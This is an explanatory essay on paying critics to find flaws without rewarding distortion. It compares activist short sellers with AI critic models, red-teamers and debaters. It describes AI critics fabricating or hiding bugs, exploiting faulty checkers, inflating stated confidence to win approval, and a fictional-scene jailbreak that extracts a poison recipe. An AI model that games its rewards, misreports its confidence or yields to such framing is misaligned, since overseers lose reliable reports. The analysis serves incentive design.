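# Paying AI Critics to Expose Flaws Without Rewarding Distortion

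## How critics are paid, in markets and in AI training

A critic is a person or an AI system that earns a reward for pointing out flaws in someone else's work. Financial markets have had such critics for decades. An activist short seller bets that a company's share price will fall, then publishes accusations against the company (the target). More recently, AI developers have begun to train and hire critics because AI systems write more code than people can carefully check, and even experts can't judge some of what these systems write without help.

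Critics who are paid to find flaws will invent or exaggerate some of them. An employer can punish false accusations or make it safe and profitable to approve the work, but then critics may keep quiet about flaws they could have found. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) produced both failures by changing the size of one payment. They trained two small language models to judge short Python programs, half of which contained a bug. The answer "correct" earned a fixed payment without being checked. The answer "buggy" earned a payment only if the model also supplied an input on which the program failed. When the payment for a proven bug was slightly too low, the models flagged at most 3% of the buggy programs. When it was about three times higher, they flagged most of the buggy programs but also about half of the correct ones. Each result comes from a single training run per model,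 though the two models behaved alike.

### The short sale

A short sale is a way to profit from a fall in price. The SEC's *An Introduction to Short Sales* (updated in September 2026), a bulletin for investors from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, explains the mechanics with a single share. With larger numbers, and with an accusation added, the trade goes like this:

1. The seller borrows 100,000 shares, usually through a broker, and immediately sells them at $50. This brings in $5,000,000. The seller now owes the lender 100,000 shares, whatever they may cost later.
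2. The seller publishes a report accusing the company of, say, inflating its sales. Some investors believe it and sell, and the price drops to $43.
3. The seller buys 100,000 shares for $4,300,000 and returns them to the lender. Traders call this step covering.
4. The difference, $700,000, belongs to the seller, minus commissions and the interest on the loan.

Now suppose the company answers the accusation convincingly and the price is back at $50 a week later. The seller keeps the $700,000, because the debt was in shares and the lender already has them back. The investors who sold at $43 bear the loss, because each share they sold is now worth $7 more. If the accusation had been true and the price had stayed down, the people who bought at $50 would have borne the loss, because they paid too much.

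Before costs, the seller's profit on this trade is 100,000 × ($50 − the price at covering). The truth of the accusation affects that profit only through the price at covering, which depends on what other investors believe by then. The seller therefore earns nothing from a true report that nobody believes, but earns the full amount from a false one that enough people believe for an afternoon, unless a court or regulator later takes the money away.

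The position can also lose money. A seller who waits until the price is back at $50 makes nothing, and one who has to buy the shares back at $60 loses $1,000,000. As the SEC bulletin warns, the possible loss has no limit, because a share price has no ceiling. While the position is open, the seller pays interest and must also hand over any dividend the company pays.

Activist short sellers ordinarily start by investigating a company. In *People Dislike Activist Short Selling (Correct)*, the columnist Matt Levine (2024) describes a seller who finds that a company is bad, shorts the stock, publishes the findings and buys the shares back at a lower price that reflects the new, accurate information. That is a useful service. ASIC's *Activist short selling campaigns in Australia* (2021), guidance from the Australian markets regulator, credits some of these sellers with exposing fraud and insolvency,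 and accepts that accurate short reports can correct excessive optimism about a company. (A short report is anything the seller publishes to bring the price down, including a social media post.) The guidance also describes "short and distort" campaigns, in which the seller distorts the price. A report can do this through false statements, but also without any, by giving an incomplete view of the facts, drawing conclusions without adequate evidence or using inflammatory language.

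The payoff is the same in both versions. The law review study *Negative Activism* (Bliss, Molk and Partnoy, 2020) points out that an investor who has bet against a company gains if its share price falls, and so has a reason to make it fall. It opens with a case from December 2019, when the investment firm Muddy Waters announced that it had bet against the hospital company NMC Health and had serious doubts about the company's reported cash, profits and debts. The shares lost more than a quarter of their value that morning. Hardly anyone outside the company could have checked its cash balance that quickly, so the first price move reflected how credible the accusation seemed.

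Some activist short sellers now tell readers to expect them to start covering almost as soon as they publish a report. According to Institutional Investor's *After Andrew Left’s Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print* (August 2026), Muddy Waters used to state that it intended to begin covering "a substantial majority" of its position when a report came out, and has since added the words "possibly all". Activist short sellers began to revise these notices after prosecutors charged one of them, Andrew Left, whom a jury convicted of securities fraud in June 2026. Spruce Point Capital, another activist short seller, has a similar warning in its terms of service. Its reasons are the cost of borrowing shares, its clients' expectations, and the danger of a short squeeze, in which a rising price forces short sellers to buy shares back and their buying pushes the price up further. These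 reasons apply to honest and dishonest sellers alike, so quick covering alone is weak evidence of bad faith. It does mean that many sellers collect most of their profit before anyone has established whether they were right.

### Three kinds of AI critic

AI developers use critics in three roles. The simplest is the critic model, a language model that reads a piece of work and writes down what is wrong with it. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes an early one, OpenAI's CriticGPT. In one example, ChatGPT was asked to write a function that opens a file only if the file is inside a directory named "/safedir". Its solution checked whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that this was insecure because files in a directory with a similar name would also pass the check. A file in "/safedir2", for instance, would be opened.

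A red-teamer attacks an AI system on its owner's behalf to find out how it fails. For example, a company might hire a red-teamer to test whether its chatbot will explain how to make a poison. The chatbot refuses a direct request, but it supplies a recipe when the red-teamer asks for a scene in a novel in which a chemist talks an apprentice through the process. The red-teamer hands over the transcript and collects a fee. Somebody still has to check whether the recipe would work, because giving out a wrong recipe is a much less serious failure than giving out a right one. Models can also do red-teaming, and they receive a score instead of a fee.

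The third role is the opponent in a debate. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a zero-sum game in which two AI systems answer the same question, then take turns making short statements to convince a human judge. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each gains by exposing a flaw in the other's case that the judge would have missed, and the hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to refute.

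In that version the debaters choose their own answers, but other versions assign them. The instructions in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) give each AI debater one of two opposing statements, make winning the primary objective and forbid conceding, so one debater may have to attack a true statement for three rounds. A model can also be both a critic and a debater, like the second model in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which criticises a solution written by the first. The first model then replies, and a judge decides.

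### How a reward becomes behaviour

An AI critic's reward in training is a number rather than money, and reinforcement learning uses that number to change the model's behaviour. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers to the same task and a scoring rule gives each one a number. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal settings to make answers with above-average scores more likely and those with below-average scores less likely. This repeats over many tasks, and the algorithm uses only the scores, with no information about how the model got them.

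A small calculation shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a program has a bug, and the model gets a reward of 1 for answering "correct" and 2 for proving a bug. It gives eight answers. Four are "correct" and get 1 each. The other four claim a bug, but only one includes an input that makes the program fail, so that one gets 2 and the other three get nothing. The average reward is 0.75. All four wrong answers are above it, while three of the four bug claims are below it and together outweigh the one that succeeded. Training therefore pushes the model toward calling the program correct. If three of the four bug claims had been proven, the average would have been 1.25, which is more than the reward for "correct", and training would have pushed the model toward reporting the bug. Bottman and Oblomkov compare the fixed reward for "correct" with the reward for a proven bug multiplied by the chance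 of proving it. To a first approximation, training favors whichever answer has the larger value. In their full account, pushing the model to answer "buggy" on faulty programs also pushes it toward that answer on sound ones.

Much depends on where the critic's score comes from. For CriticGPT, contractors rated critiques, a second model learned to predict the ratings, and the critic was trained to score well on those predictions. It learned to write critiques that raters would probably like, which is close to learning to write correct ones as long as raters can tell correct critiques from incorrect ones. To help them, McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to plant bugs in the code, so that raters knew of at least one flaw that a good critique should mention.

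Other critics get their score from a program. In *SWE-Critix* (2026), a critic model judges the work of a coding agent, an AI system that programs on its own. The critic earns +1 if its verdict agrees with the software tests and −1 if it does not. That −1 is a stake, which the critic loses by being wrong. Automatic scoring removes the human rater's gullibility, but the scoring program can have faults too. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes one checker that accepts the first number in a response as the final answer to a math problem, and another that takes printed text as evidence that a program works. In training, such a fault does more harm than random noise would, because a model that exploits it by chance scores well and becomes more likely to do it again.

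### Missed flaws and false alarms

A critic can make two errors. It can miss a flaw, or it can raise a false alarm by alleging a flaw that does not exist or does not matter. A true complaint about a flaw that does not matter counts as a false alarm because it can still waste a reader's time, as when an automated reviewer objects to a typo in private research notes.

Reducing one of these errors tends to increase the other. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, but also more likely to include an invented or trivial one. Models that invented bugs more often also caught more real ones. Trying to reduce false alarms can also hide real flaws. In *Self-Evolving Static Analysis via LLM Pseudo-Labeling* (2026), an AI critic flagged probable false alarms in the output of security scanning programs, and an AI agent revised the programs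 to remove them. Of the 665 warnings the agent removed, 97 (about one in seven) had pointed to real vulnerabilities.

False alarms are especially troublesome when real flaws are rare. Suppose a fairly good critic examines 1,000 programs, 10 of which have a serious flaw. It finds 9 of the 10 but wrongly accuses one in ten of the 990 sound programs, so it makes 99 false accusations along with its 9 true ones. Its confirmation rate, the share of its allegations that a later check finds to be real, is 9 out of 108, or one in twelve. If each check takes half an hour, the validator (the person, program or model that does the checking) spends 54 hours on the allegations, nearly 50 of them on false ones. Human validators who face so many false alarms soon stop reading carefully. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had this problem when they offered money for bug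 reports.

If the same critic reviews 1,000 programs of which 500 are flawed, it makes 450 true accusations and 50 false ones. Nine in ten of its accusations are now correct, although the critic is no better than before. Researchers often test AI critics on sets in which half or more of the items contain a flaw, so a high confirmation rate on such a set is a poor guide to the rate on ordinary work.

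Whether one true accusation in twelve is good enough depends on what the errors cost. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, who built an automated code reviewer at OpenAI, put the value of reporting a finding as

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

If one in twelve findings is correct, a correct one has to save more than twelve times the cost of a check plus eleven times the damage from a false alarm. Finding a hole in a bank's login page might easily save that much, but finding a clumsy variable name would not. Trębacz and colleagues chose to let the reviewer that programmers see miss somewhat more bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because people ignore a noisy tool. They accept more false alarms in return for fewer missed bugs in the automatic checks that score a model during training,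 since no programmer has to read each warning.

The table compares four critics by who pays them, who decides whether they have earned the payment, and when. It includes the bug hunter, who looks for security flaws in other people's software and reports them for a bounty.

| Critic | Who pays | Who decides | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activist short seller | Investors on the other side of the trades | Everyone who buys or sells the shares after the report | At covering, which may begin on publication |
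| Bug hunter | The software's owner | A validator who works for the owner or for a bounty platform | After the validator accepts the report |
| Critic model | The developer, through a training score | Human raters, a model that predicts their ratings, or an automatic test | During training, after each batch of critiques |
| Debater | The developer, through a training score | The judge | At the end of each debate |

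## What theory predicts about a critic who profits from being believed

### When a guess pays

Suppose a critic believes that a flaw is real with probability p. The critic earns b if a validator confirms the flaw and loses c if the validator rejects it. Assume for now that the validator is always right. A report then earns pb − (1 − p)c on average and silence earns nothing, so reporting pays whenever

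p > c/(b + c).

With a reward of $900 and a penalty of $100, the critic gains by reporting anything it thinks is more than 10% likely to be real. To deter claims that are probably false, the penalty has to rise to $900. With no penalty the threshold is zero, and the critic gains from any guess that earns more on average than it costs to write up, which is almost nothing for a language model. The formula assumes that the critic cares only about average earnings. That is roughly right for a model in training, but a person who can't afford to lose $900 will want better odds.

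*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) applies the same rule to exams for AI models. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so answering raises a model's expected score only if its confidence exceeds the threshold t. A penalty of 1 point sets the threshold at 50%, and a penalty of 9 points sets it at 90%. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper surveys mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so a model scores highest by guessing whenever it is unsure. The paper recommends stating the threshold in the instructions. If the threshold is hidden, no model that is sometimes wrong can be best under every threshold, because an answer held with 60% confidence should be given under some thresholds and withheld under others.

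Validators also make mistakes. If a validator passes a fabricated claim with probability f, a fabrication earns fb − (1 − f)c on average, and it stops paying only when

c/b > f/(1 − f).

The penalty must therefore exceed one ninth of the reward when the validator's error rate is 10%, three sevenths when it is 30%, and the whole reward when it is 50%.

Without a penalty, a critic can keep submitting fabrications until one passes. Suppose the validator passes 5% of fabrications and a critic submits 20. If the validator's errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. On average one passes, and the critic earns b. A penalty of b/19 for each rejected claim would cancel that gain, since the other 19 claims would cost the critic b in total.

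The independence assumption can overstate or understate what a critic gains by submitting many fabrications. If the validator always judges the same claim the same way, 20 copies of one fabrication are no better than a single copy. But a critic that notices which kind of fabrication gets through can submit 20 of that kind. The f in the formula should therefore be the pass rate of the best fabrications the critic can find, which may be far above the average. A validator that passes 5% of all fabricated bugs might pass 40% of those involving rare timing errors, because such bugs are hard to reproduce. The penalty would then have to exceed two thirds of the reward to make those fabrications unprofitable.

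It would be tempting to set a very high penalty and be done with it. The trouble is that validators also reject real flaws. Suppose the validator passes a real flaw with probability s. A report then gets through with probability ps + (1 − p)f, and reporting pays only when

p > [c/(b + c) − f] / (s − f).

Suppose the penalty equals the reward and the validator wrongly accepts 10% of false reports (f = 10%). If the validator recognises 90% of real flaws, the critic should report anything it thinks is more than 50% likely to be a flaw. If the validator recognises only 60% of them, the threshold rises to 80%, and a critic who is 70% sure keeps quiet. High penalties discourage critics from reporting the flaws that are hardest to demonstrate, some of which may be the most serious.

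### Paying for stated confidence

Under a simple reward and penalty, a critic who is 55% sure and a critic who is 99% sure may file the same report. A proper scoring rule rewards critics for reporting how sure they are. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) defines a strictly proper rule as one under which the expected score is highest only when the stated probability equals the true one. The standard example is the Brier score, which penalizes the critic by the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if the flaw is real, 0 if it isn't).

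Take a critic who believes that a flaw is real with probability 0.7 and states the probability r. The expected charge is

0.7(1 − r)² + 0.3r² = (r − 0.7)² + 0.21.

The critic cannot reduce the 0.21, which comes from its own uncertainty, but it keeps the rest of the expected penalty at zero by saying 0.7. Saying 0.99 would raise the expected penalty from 0.21 to about 0.29. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) uses the same belief of 0.7 to compare the Brier score with log loss, another proper rule. Under log loss, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the critic gave to what happened. A critic who says 0.99 about a flaw that does not exist receives a penalty of 0.98 under the Brier score and 4.6 under log loss. The guide recommends log loss where false confidence would be catastrophic.

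That severity can backfire if the developer also rewards correct answers. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) adds a scoring rule to a reward of 1 for a correct answer. With the Brier score, a model that honestly states its probability p of being correct earns p² on average, so answers that are more likely to be correct always earn more. With log loss, the expected reward falls as p rises from zero to about 0.27, then rises. A critic could therefore do better by filing a complaint it knows is nonsense than one with a 30% chance of being right. If it states its confidence honestly, the nonsense complaint earns 0, while the other earns −0.31 on average.

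The Brier version also has a problem. A critic that states its confidence honestly has an expected reward of p², which is never negative. If silence earns nothing, the critic gains by reporting every guess, and the reader gets a long list of weak complaints with accurate confidence labels. A fee of 0.25 per complaint would keep out those with less than an even chance of being right. Because the fee doesn't depend on the confidence stated, the critic would still do best by stating it honestly.

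All of this breaks down if the critic also profits from being believed. Lovén and colleagues study an AI agent that states its confidence before acting, needs an overseer's approval to act, and earns something extra when it gets approval. A critic whose complaint brings a bonus if the owner acts on it is in the same position. Let B be the size of that bonus relative to the weight on the Brier score, and q(r) the chance that the owner acts on a complaint stated with confidence r. For small bonuses, the critic's best statement is approximately

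r = p + (B/2) × q′(p),

where q′(p) is how steeply the owner's willingness to act rises with stated confidence. If it rises one for one and B is 0.2, a critic who believes 0.7 says 0.8. If the owner instead acts on anything at 0.9 or above, the critic compares the bonus with the charge for exaggerating, which is (0.9 − 0.7)², or 0.04. A bonus only slightly larger than that is enough to turn every 0.7 into a 0.9.

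An owner who knows the size of the bonus can correct for it, which is the paper's most useful result for anyone designing such a system. If the owner wants to act only on complaints with at least a 70% chance of being right, and the bonus B is 0.04, the bar should be 0.9. Critics who believe anything from 0.7 to 0.9 will all report 0.9, while those below 0.7 would lose more by exaggerating than they would gain from the bonus. The owner then acts on the right complaints, even though some of the reported probabilities are inflated. This correction fails if the bonus varies from case to case. It also fails here once B exceeds 0.09, because the bar would have to be higher than 1. Detecting the exaggeration afterwards is slow because the number of claims that must be checked grows with the inverse square of the inflation. An inflation of 0.1 takes on the order of a hundred checks, and one of 0.05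 takes four times as many. The critic can also learn to exaggerate without planning to. Lovén and colleagues prove that, for a certain class of models, ordinary reinforcement learning under the Brier score drifts away from honest reports as soon as approval carries any reward.

Every scoring rule needs an outcome that somebody eventually observes. This requirement is easy to meet when a critic claims that a program crashes on a certain input, but hard to meet when the claim is that a safety plan would fail in circumstances that may never arise. Economists have looked for ways to pay for honest reports without an outcome, mostly by scoring each person's report against the reports of others, a method known as peer prediction. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) builds this method into a prediction market (a market in which people bet on the answer to a question)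 and shows that honest reporting remains the best strategy under nearly the same assumptions as in an ordinary prediction market. *Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes settling the bets on evidence that participants submit. Somebody then has to verify that evidence, and a critic who helps verify the evidence for its own accusation has an obvious reason to judge it favorably. The paper concedes that the guarantees of peer prediction do not carry over cleanly when verifiers can also bet.

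### Why short sellers publish

An activist short seller profits only from being believed, with no scoring rule or validator. It isn't obvious why a trader would publicize criticism, since the textbook advice to anyone who knows that a share is overpriced is to say nothing and sell as much as possible before others find out.

*How Constraining Are Limits to Arbitrage?* (Ljungqvist and Qian, 2014) argues that small investors have too little money to push down the price of an overvalued stock by themselves, as textbook arbitrage requires. The shares of dubious companies are often scarce and expensive to borrow, and the price may rise further before it falls, which can force a short seller to close the position at a loss. Outside investors are reluctant to supply more capital because they can't tell a short seller who is wrong from one who is merely early. The company's existing shareholders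 don't have these problems because they can sell shares they already own, so the short seller publishes the evidence to persuade them to sell.

The short position then needs to be only large enough to pay for the research. A seller who has spent $200,000 on investigators and can borrow $2 million worth of shares breaks even, before fees, if the price falls by 10%. If publication brings that fall within days, the seller also pays little interest and has less time to be caught by a rising price. The trading data that Ljungqvist and Qian collected fit this account. After a report came out, abnormal short selling stopped and trading by existing shareholders rose more than fivefold. The cost of opening a new short position rose by 52% on average.

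Only sellers whose earlier claims had proved correct could induce those shareholders to sell. Sellers earned significant profits only from reports with new facts, not from reinterpretations of published accounts. If that holds generally, critics who want to be believed also have a reason to do real research.

The audience's limited attention also restricts what a critic can profitably publicize. *Advertising Arbitrage* (Kovbasyuk and Pagano, 2022) models an investor with a short horizon who advertises private information to speed up the price correction. Advertising too many shares at once overloads the audience, so the investor usually does best to concentrate on a few. The investor gains more from advertising when the mispricing is larger and the information is more precise, but less when the information is more complex. A short seller in this position therefore has reason to avoid making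 many weak accusations, but also to pass over a real fraud if the accounting is too complicated to explain easily.

In the model in Schmidt (2020), *Stock Market Rumors and Credibility*, a short horizon can make a seller's rumour more credible, even though a seller who closes a position quickly can be gone before the truth comes out. The result depends on whether the investors who hear the rumour gather information themselves. Roughly, a seller who must close soon needs to convince others soon, and if they are going to check, it helps to point them to something that will survive the check. Schmidt finds only suggestive support for this in takeover rumours from US newspapers. The argument is much weaker where listeners can't check in time, as with NMC Health's cash balance on the morning of the accusation.

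### Trust as the only stake

Nobody should believe a critic who profits from being believed if the critic is known to be purely self-interested and will speak only once. Klumpp (2006) explains why in *Communication in Financial Markets with Several Informed Traders*. A trader who knows good news about a share could sell it short, announce bad news, cover at the lower price, and then use the proceeds to buy the share and wait for the good news to emerge. Investors who understand this will ignore the announcement. They have reason to believe the critic only if they think the critic may be honest regardless of profit, or if the critic will speak again and has a reputation to protect.

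Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, combined the two in what became the standard model, and Mitts (2020), in *Short and Distort*, restates it compactly. An asset will turn out to be worth either $1 or nothing. Both are equally likely, so it trades at $0.50. A commentator privately receives a signal about which it will be, and the signal is right with probability a. The commentator then announces good news or bad news. Investors think that with probability ρ the commentator is honest and passes on the signal. Otherwise the commentator is an opportunist, who passes it on truthfully with probability q and inverts it the rest of the time. The chance that the announcement is right is therefore

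π = ρa + (1 − ρ)[aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)].

The expression in square brackets covers the two ways an opportunist can be right, by truthfully reporting a correct signal or by inverting a wrong one. Good news moves the price to π, and bad news moves it to 1 − π. Once the asset has paid out, investors revise their trust ρ to aρ/π if the announcement was correct, or to (1 − a)ρ/(1 − π) if it was wrong.

Suppose the signal is right 80% of the time, investors start with a trust of 0.90, and the opportunist is, for simplicity, a liar who always inverts the signal, so q is 0. Then π = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and bad news moves the price from $0.50 to $0.26.

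Suppose the liar has received a good signal. Shorting at $0.50, announcing bad news and covering at $0.26 earns $0.24 a share. The liar can then buy at $0.26 an asset worth $0.80 on average, for an expected gain of another $0.54. An honest commentator with a bad signal earns the same $0.24 when the price falls, but expects only $0.06 more by waiting, because the asset is worth about $0.20. In a single round, then, lying earns more than twice as much as honesty.

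Lying hurts the liar in later rounds if the announcement turns out to be wrong. Trust falls from 0.90 to 0.69 after one wrong call and to 0.36 after a second. An honest commentator makes two wrong calls in a row with probability 0.2², or 4%, and a liar does so with probability 0.8², or 64%. Multiplying these by the initial probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.036 and 0.064, so the chance that the commentator is honest is now 0.036/(0.036 + 0.064), or 36%.

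| The liar's situation | Investors' trust | Price after bad news | Gain from shorting at $0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report | 0.90 | $0.26 | $0.24 |
| After one wrong call | 0.69 | $0.38 | $0.12 |
| After two wrong calls | 0.36 | $0.58 | −$0.08 |
| Under a new name | 0.90 | $0.26 | $0.24 |

In the third row, bad news raises the price, an odd result that comes from the simplification. Once investors think the commentator is more likely than not to be a habitual inverter, they do the opposite of what they hear. A cleverer opportunist would avoid this. In the original model, opportunists choose how often to lie, and they tell the truth often enough to keep some of their credibility.

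Opportunists can get away with lying because even an honest commentator's information is imperfect. If the signal were always right, a single wrong call would prove dishonesty, and the formula would set trust to zero. With a signal that is right 80% of the time, an honest commentator is wrong in one case out of five, so a liar's wrong calls can pass for honest mistakes. Benabou and Laroque conclude that opportunists can manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out. Reputation should therefore discipline a critic best where the critic has little excuse for being wrong. For example, it should work better on someone who claims to have run a program and seen it crash than on someone who claims that a company's growth "looks unsustainable".

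The model also assumes that the truth comes out between one report and the next, and that investors know how accurate an honest commentator would be. Neither assumption is safe. An accusation of fraud can remain unresolved for years, and until it is resolved, investors' trust in the accuser doesn't change.

Competition can partly replace reputation in keeping traders honest. Klumpp adds more informed traders to the same market, each with an independent signal. If there are enough of them and the others report honestly, the price after the announcements will be close to the true value whatever any one trader says. A trader with a favorable signal who sold short and announced bad news would probably lose money, so it is better to buy and tell the truth, even if nobody will remember the announcement next time. But competition only deters lies about whether the news is good or bad. A trader with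 a weak signal still gains a little by presenting it as strong, so investors can believe that the news is bad while ignoring any claim about how certain it is. The result also depends on the signals being independent, so ten critics who all copied the same leaked document, or ten copies of one AI model, may provide little more information than one critic.

### Starting again under a new name

Reputation fails in the bottom row of the table because a commentator who has been wrong twice can open a new account and regain a trust of 0.90. Mitts points out that this lets liars escape the model's penalty even when signals are perfect, because investors' trust falls to zero only for the old name. He expects manipulators to act while a pseudonym is still trusted and disappear once the market has caught on, and he found price patterns consistent with this in articles by pseudonymous short sellers.

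Investors who refuse to trust any pseudonymous author lose real information, as long as some of those authors are honest. Mitts argues that even honest authors have reasons to hide their names. An employer may forbid them to publish, and a company can sue over a report that is entirely true and make its author spend years and a great deal of money proving it.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, modeled how much a community loses when its members can change names freely. In their model, randomly paired strangers repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, both get nothing. Everyone can look up the history of any name. With permanent names, full cooperation is stable because people can punish whoever cheated in the previous round and cooperate with everyone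 else. With free name changes, a cheater can return as a newcomer and escape punishment.

The obvious fix is to treat newcomers badly until they have built up a record. This deters name changes, but it also harms honest newcomers. In principle, a community could avoid that harm by threatening to stop cooperating altogether if anyone ever cheats. The threat keeps everyone honest only until someone cheats out of malice or by mistake, and then all cooperation ends. Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large population where this kind of cheating occasionally happens, no arrangement achieves substantially more cooperation than treating newcomers badly does.

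Friedman and Resnick then consider charging an entry fee for each name, which would let people trust newcomers but exclude those with little to gain from taking part. In the worked case above, taking a new name after one wrong call raises the liar's profit on the next short sale from about $0.12 to $0.24 a share, or by roughly $12,000 on 100,000 shares. A fee of that size would cancel the advantage for one report, but it would also keep out an honest analyst who could afford to short only a few thousand shares. Friedman and Resnick prefer a certificate that gives each person exactly one name per community, with no link to their legal identity, so that a whistleblower can stay anonymous but can't return under a new name.

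A developer that runs its own AI critics is in a better position than a stock exchange because it controls their identities. It can keep a permanent record for each critic and make the critic's later rewards depend on that record. If it instead scores each critique separately, every report in effect comes from a new critic with no reputation to lose.

### Misleading without lying

A critic who never says anything false can also profit from misleading people. *Rumors* (Van Bommel, 2003) models an informed investor with little capital who spreads true but imprecise tips. Suppose a share trades at $50 and investors think it is worth between $30 and $70. A credible tip to sell tells them only that the value is below $50, so the price drops to $40, the middle of the lower half. If the investor privately knows that the share is worth $47, they can short it at $50 before giving the tip, earn $10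 as the price falls, then buy at $40 and earn another $7 as it recovers. If the share were worth $32, the investor would keep the short position instead.

In Van Bommel's model, followers also profit on average because the tips contain real information. The losses fall on uninformed people who had to trade for other reasons. The price can therefore fall and recover after a true report. The main version of the model assumes that the tipster doesn't lie. Klumpp notes that once Van Bommel allows false tips, a one-off tip from an opportunist loses its credibility, as in Benabou and Laroque.

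Gelsomini (2024), in *On the Profitability of Rumors*, reworked the model and found that the second trade often can't be profitable. If random rumours are common and informed ones rare, a tip hardly moves the price, and trading costs cancel out the profit. The second trade also can't be profitable if investors already know the share's value to within a narrow range. Nor can it be if the share must be worth either a lot or very little, because the price then has no room to overshoot. By this account, the scheme works best against companies whose value is very uncertain, in a market where random rumours aren't already common.

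Selective reporting is a more deliberate way to mislead. In Gao and Lu's *A Theory of Investors' Disclosure* (2024), the investor has two pieces of evidence and cannot make false statements about either. Their example is a coffee chain whose receipts show fewer items per order. That is bad news if regular customers are buying less, but good news if the chain is attracting new customers who place small orders. The investor may know which explanation is correct, and can take a long or short position before publishing.

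Suppose the shares trade at $50 and the receipts alone would push them to $43. The investor also knows that new customers explain the drop and that the shares are really worth $52. Publishing everything and betting on a rise would earn $2 a share, while publishing only the receipts and betting on a fall would earn $7. The investor therefore leaves out the explanation, and other investors sell shares they ought to buy. If the full evidence implied a value of $60, the investor would publish everything and earn $10. In general, the investor discloses extreme evidence and withholds moderate evidence, so evidence that would only have softened an accusation goes missing. The other investors in the model are fully rational. They suspect that something may be missing and so mark the price down less, but they can't tell which reports are incomplete.

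This investor is restrained by the chance, x, that somebody else reveals the truth before the position is closed. In the example, hiding the explanation earns $7 if nobody reveals it and loses $2 if somebody does, for an average of 7 − 9x dollars. Publishing everything always earns $2, so it earns more on average than hiding once x exceeds five ninths. An investor who plans to close the position within hours only needs to worry about somebody revealing the truth during those hours.

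Gao and Lu find that a company better able to answer accusations doesn't necessarily face fewer misleading ones. A better-informed company can more often supply the explanation that an investor left out of a report, which hurts that investor. But other investors also come to expect an answer. When none arrives, they assume the worst and the price falls further, so a one-sided report becomes more profitable when the company happens to have no answer ready.

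## How often short sellers' allegations were confirmed

Theory predicts that activist short sellers will publish both accurate and misleading reports, but not in what proportions. Researchers have tried to measure the proportions by following accusations until a fine, bankruptcy or other event seemed to settle the matter. In two such studies, later events confirmed about a third of the accusations. Many of the rest may also have been true, since often nobody with the power to check them did.

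### Two confirmation rates

*Short Campaigns by Hedge Funds* (Appel and Fos, 2019) covers 323 campaigns that 53 hedge funds ran under their own names between 1996 and 2019. (The figures here come from the paper's 2023 version.) A campaign is one fund's public case against one company, which may begin with a long report, a television interview or a talk at an investment conference. About 27% of the campaigns claimed only that the shares were too expensive. The others named a particular problem, such as false accounts or a defective product.

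Appel and Fos studied 171 campaigns that each made a specific accusation. After reading the news and financial reports that followed, they judged that the accusation had been confirmed in 34% of the campaigns, or about 58. They did not count a falling share price as confirmation.

Appel and Fos were generous in counting some campaigns as successes. In 2013 the fund Kerrisdale Capital argued that the chip company EZChip was vulnerable to competition. Six months later Cisco announced a new network processor and EZChip's shares fell 18%, so Appel and Fos counted the campaign as a success. In 2016 Kerrisdale said that Adeptus Health had saturated its markets and had unhappy customers. The company fired its chief executive later that year and filed for bankruptcy the next. Appel and Fos counted this campaign too, but conceded that nobody can attribute those events solely to the problems Kerrisdale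 had named.

Herbalife, which sells nutritional supplements, is harder to classify. In 2012 the hedge fund manager Bill Ackman called it a pyramid scheme. In 2016 the company settled charges by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, that it had misled consumers. Bliss and colleagues report that Herbalife agreed to pay $200 million, hire an outside monitor and substantially change some of its business practices. But the FTC stopped short of calling it a pyramid scheme. Appel and Fos counted the accusation as confirmed and admit that the decision was partly subjective. A stricter standard would have given a rate below 34%.

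Antonis Kartapanis studied only accusations of fraud, in a 2019 working paper. According to Bocconi Students Investment Club's *Activist Short-Sellers* (2023), his sample had 159 cases. The SEC or attorneys investigated 43% of the cases (about 68), and fraud was confirmed in 30% of all cases (about 48). If all the confirmations came from those investigations, about 70% of the investigated accusations were confirmed, and about 91 of the 111 unconfirmed accusations were not investigated. Investigators presumably choose the stronger cases, so the uninvestigated accusations were probably true less often, but the lack of confirmation doesn't show that they were false.

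The chance of confirmation depended heavily on whether an accusation was verifiable. Appel and Fos use this term for accusations that could be proved or refuted with evidence that already existed when the fund made them, for instance in the company's own books. "This company will lose customers to its competitors" is not verifiable, because the evidence does not exist yet. Verifiable accusations were about 24 percentage points more likely to prove correct, which implies that roughly half of them were confirmed, compared with a little over a quarter of the rest. Once Appel and Fos took verifiability into account, whether the accusation concerned fraud, debt, competitors or a bad product made no clear difference.

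### What happened to the accused companies

Ljungqvist and Qian counted refutations instead of confirmations. They followed 332 reports that 17 short sellers published against 113 US-listed companies between July 2006 and December 2011. Of these reports, 285 presented new facts that raised serious concerns. The SEC, the Department of Justice, a stock exchange or another independent party later disproved 19% of the 285.

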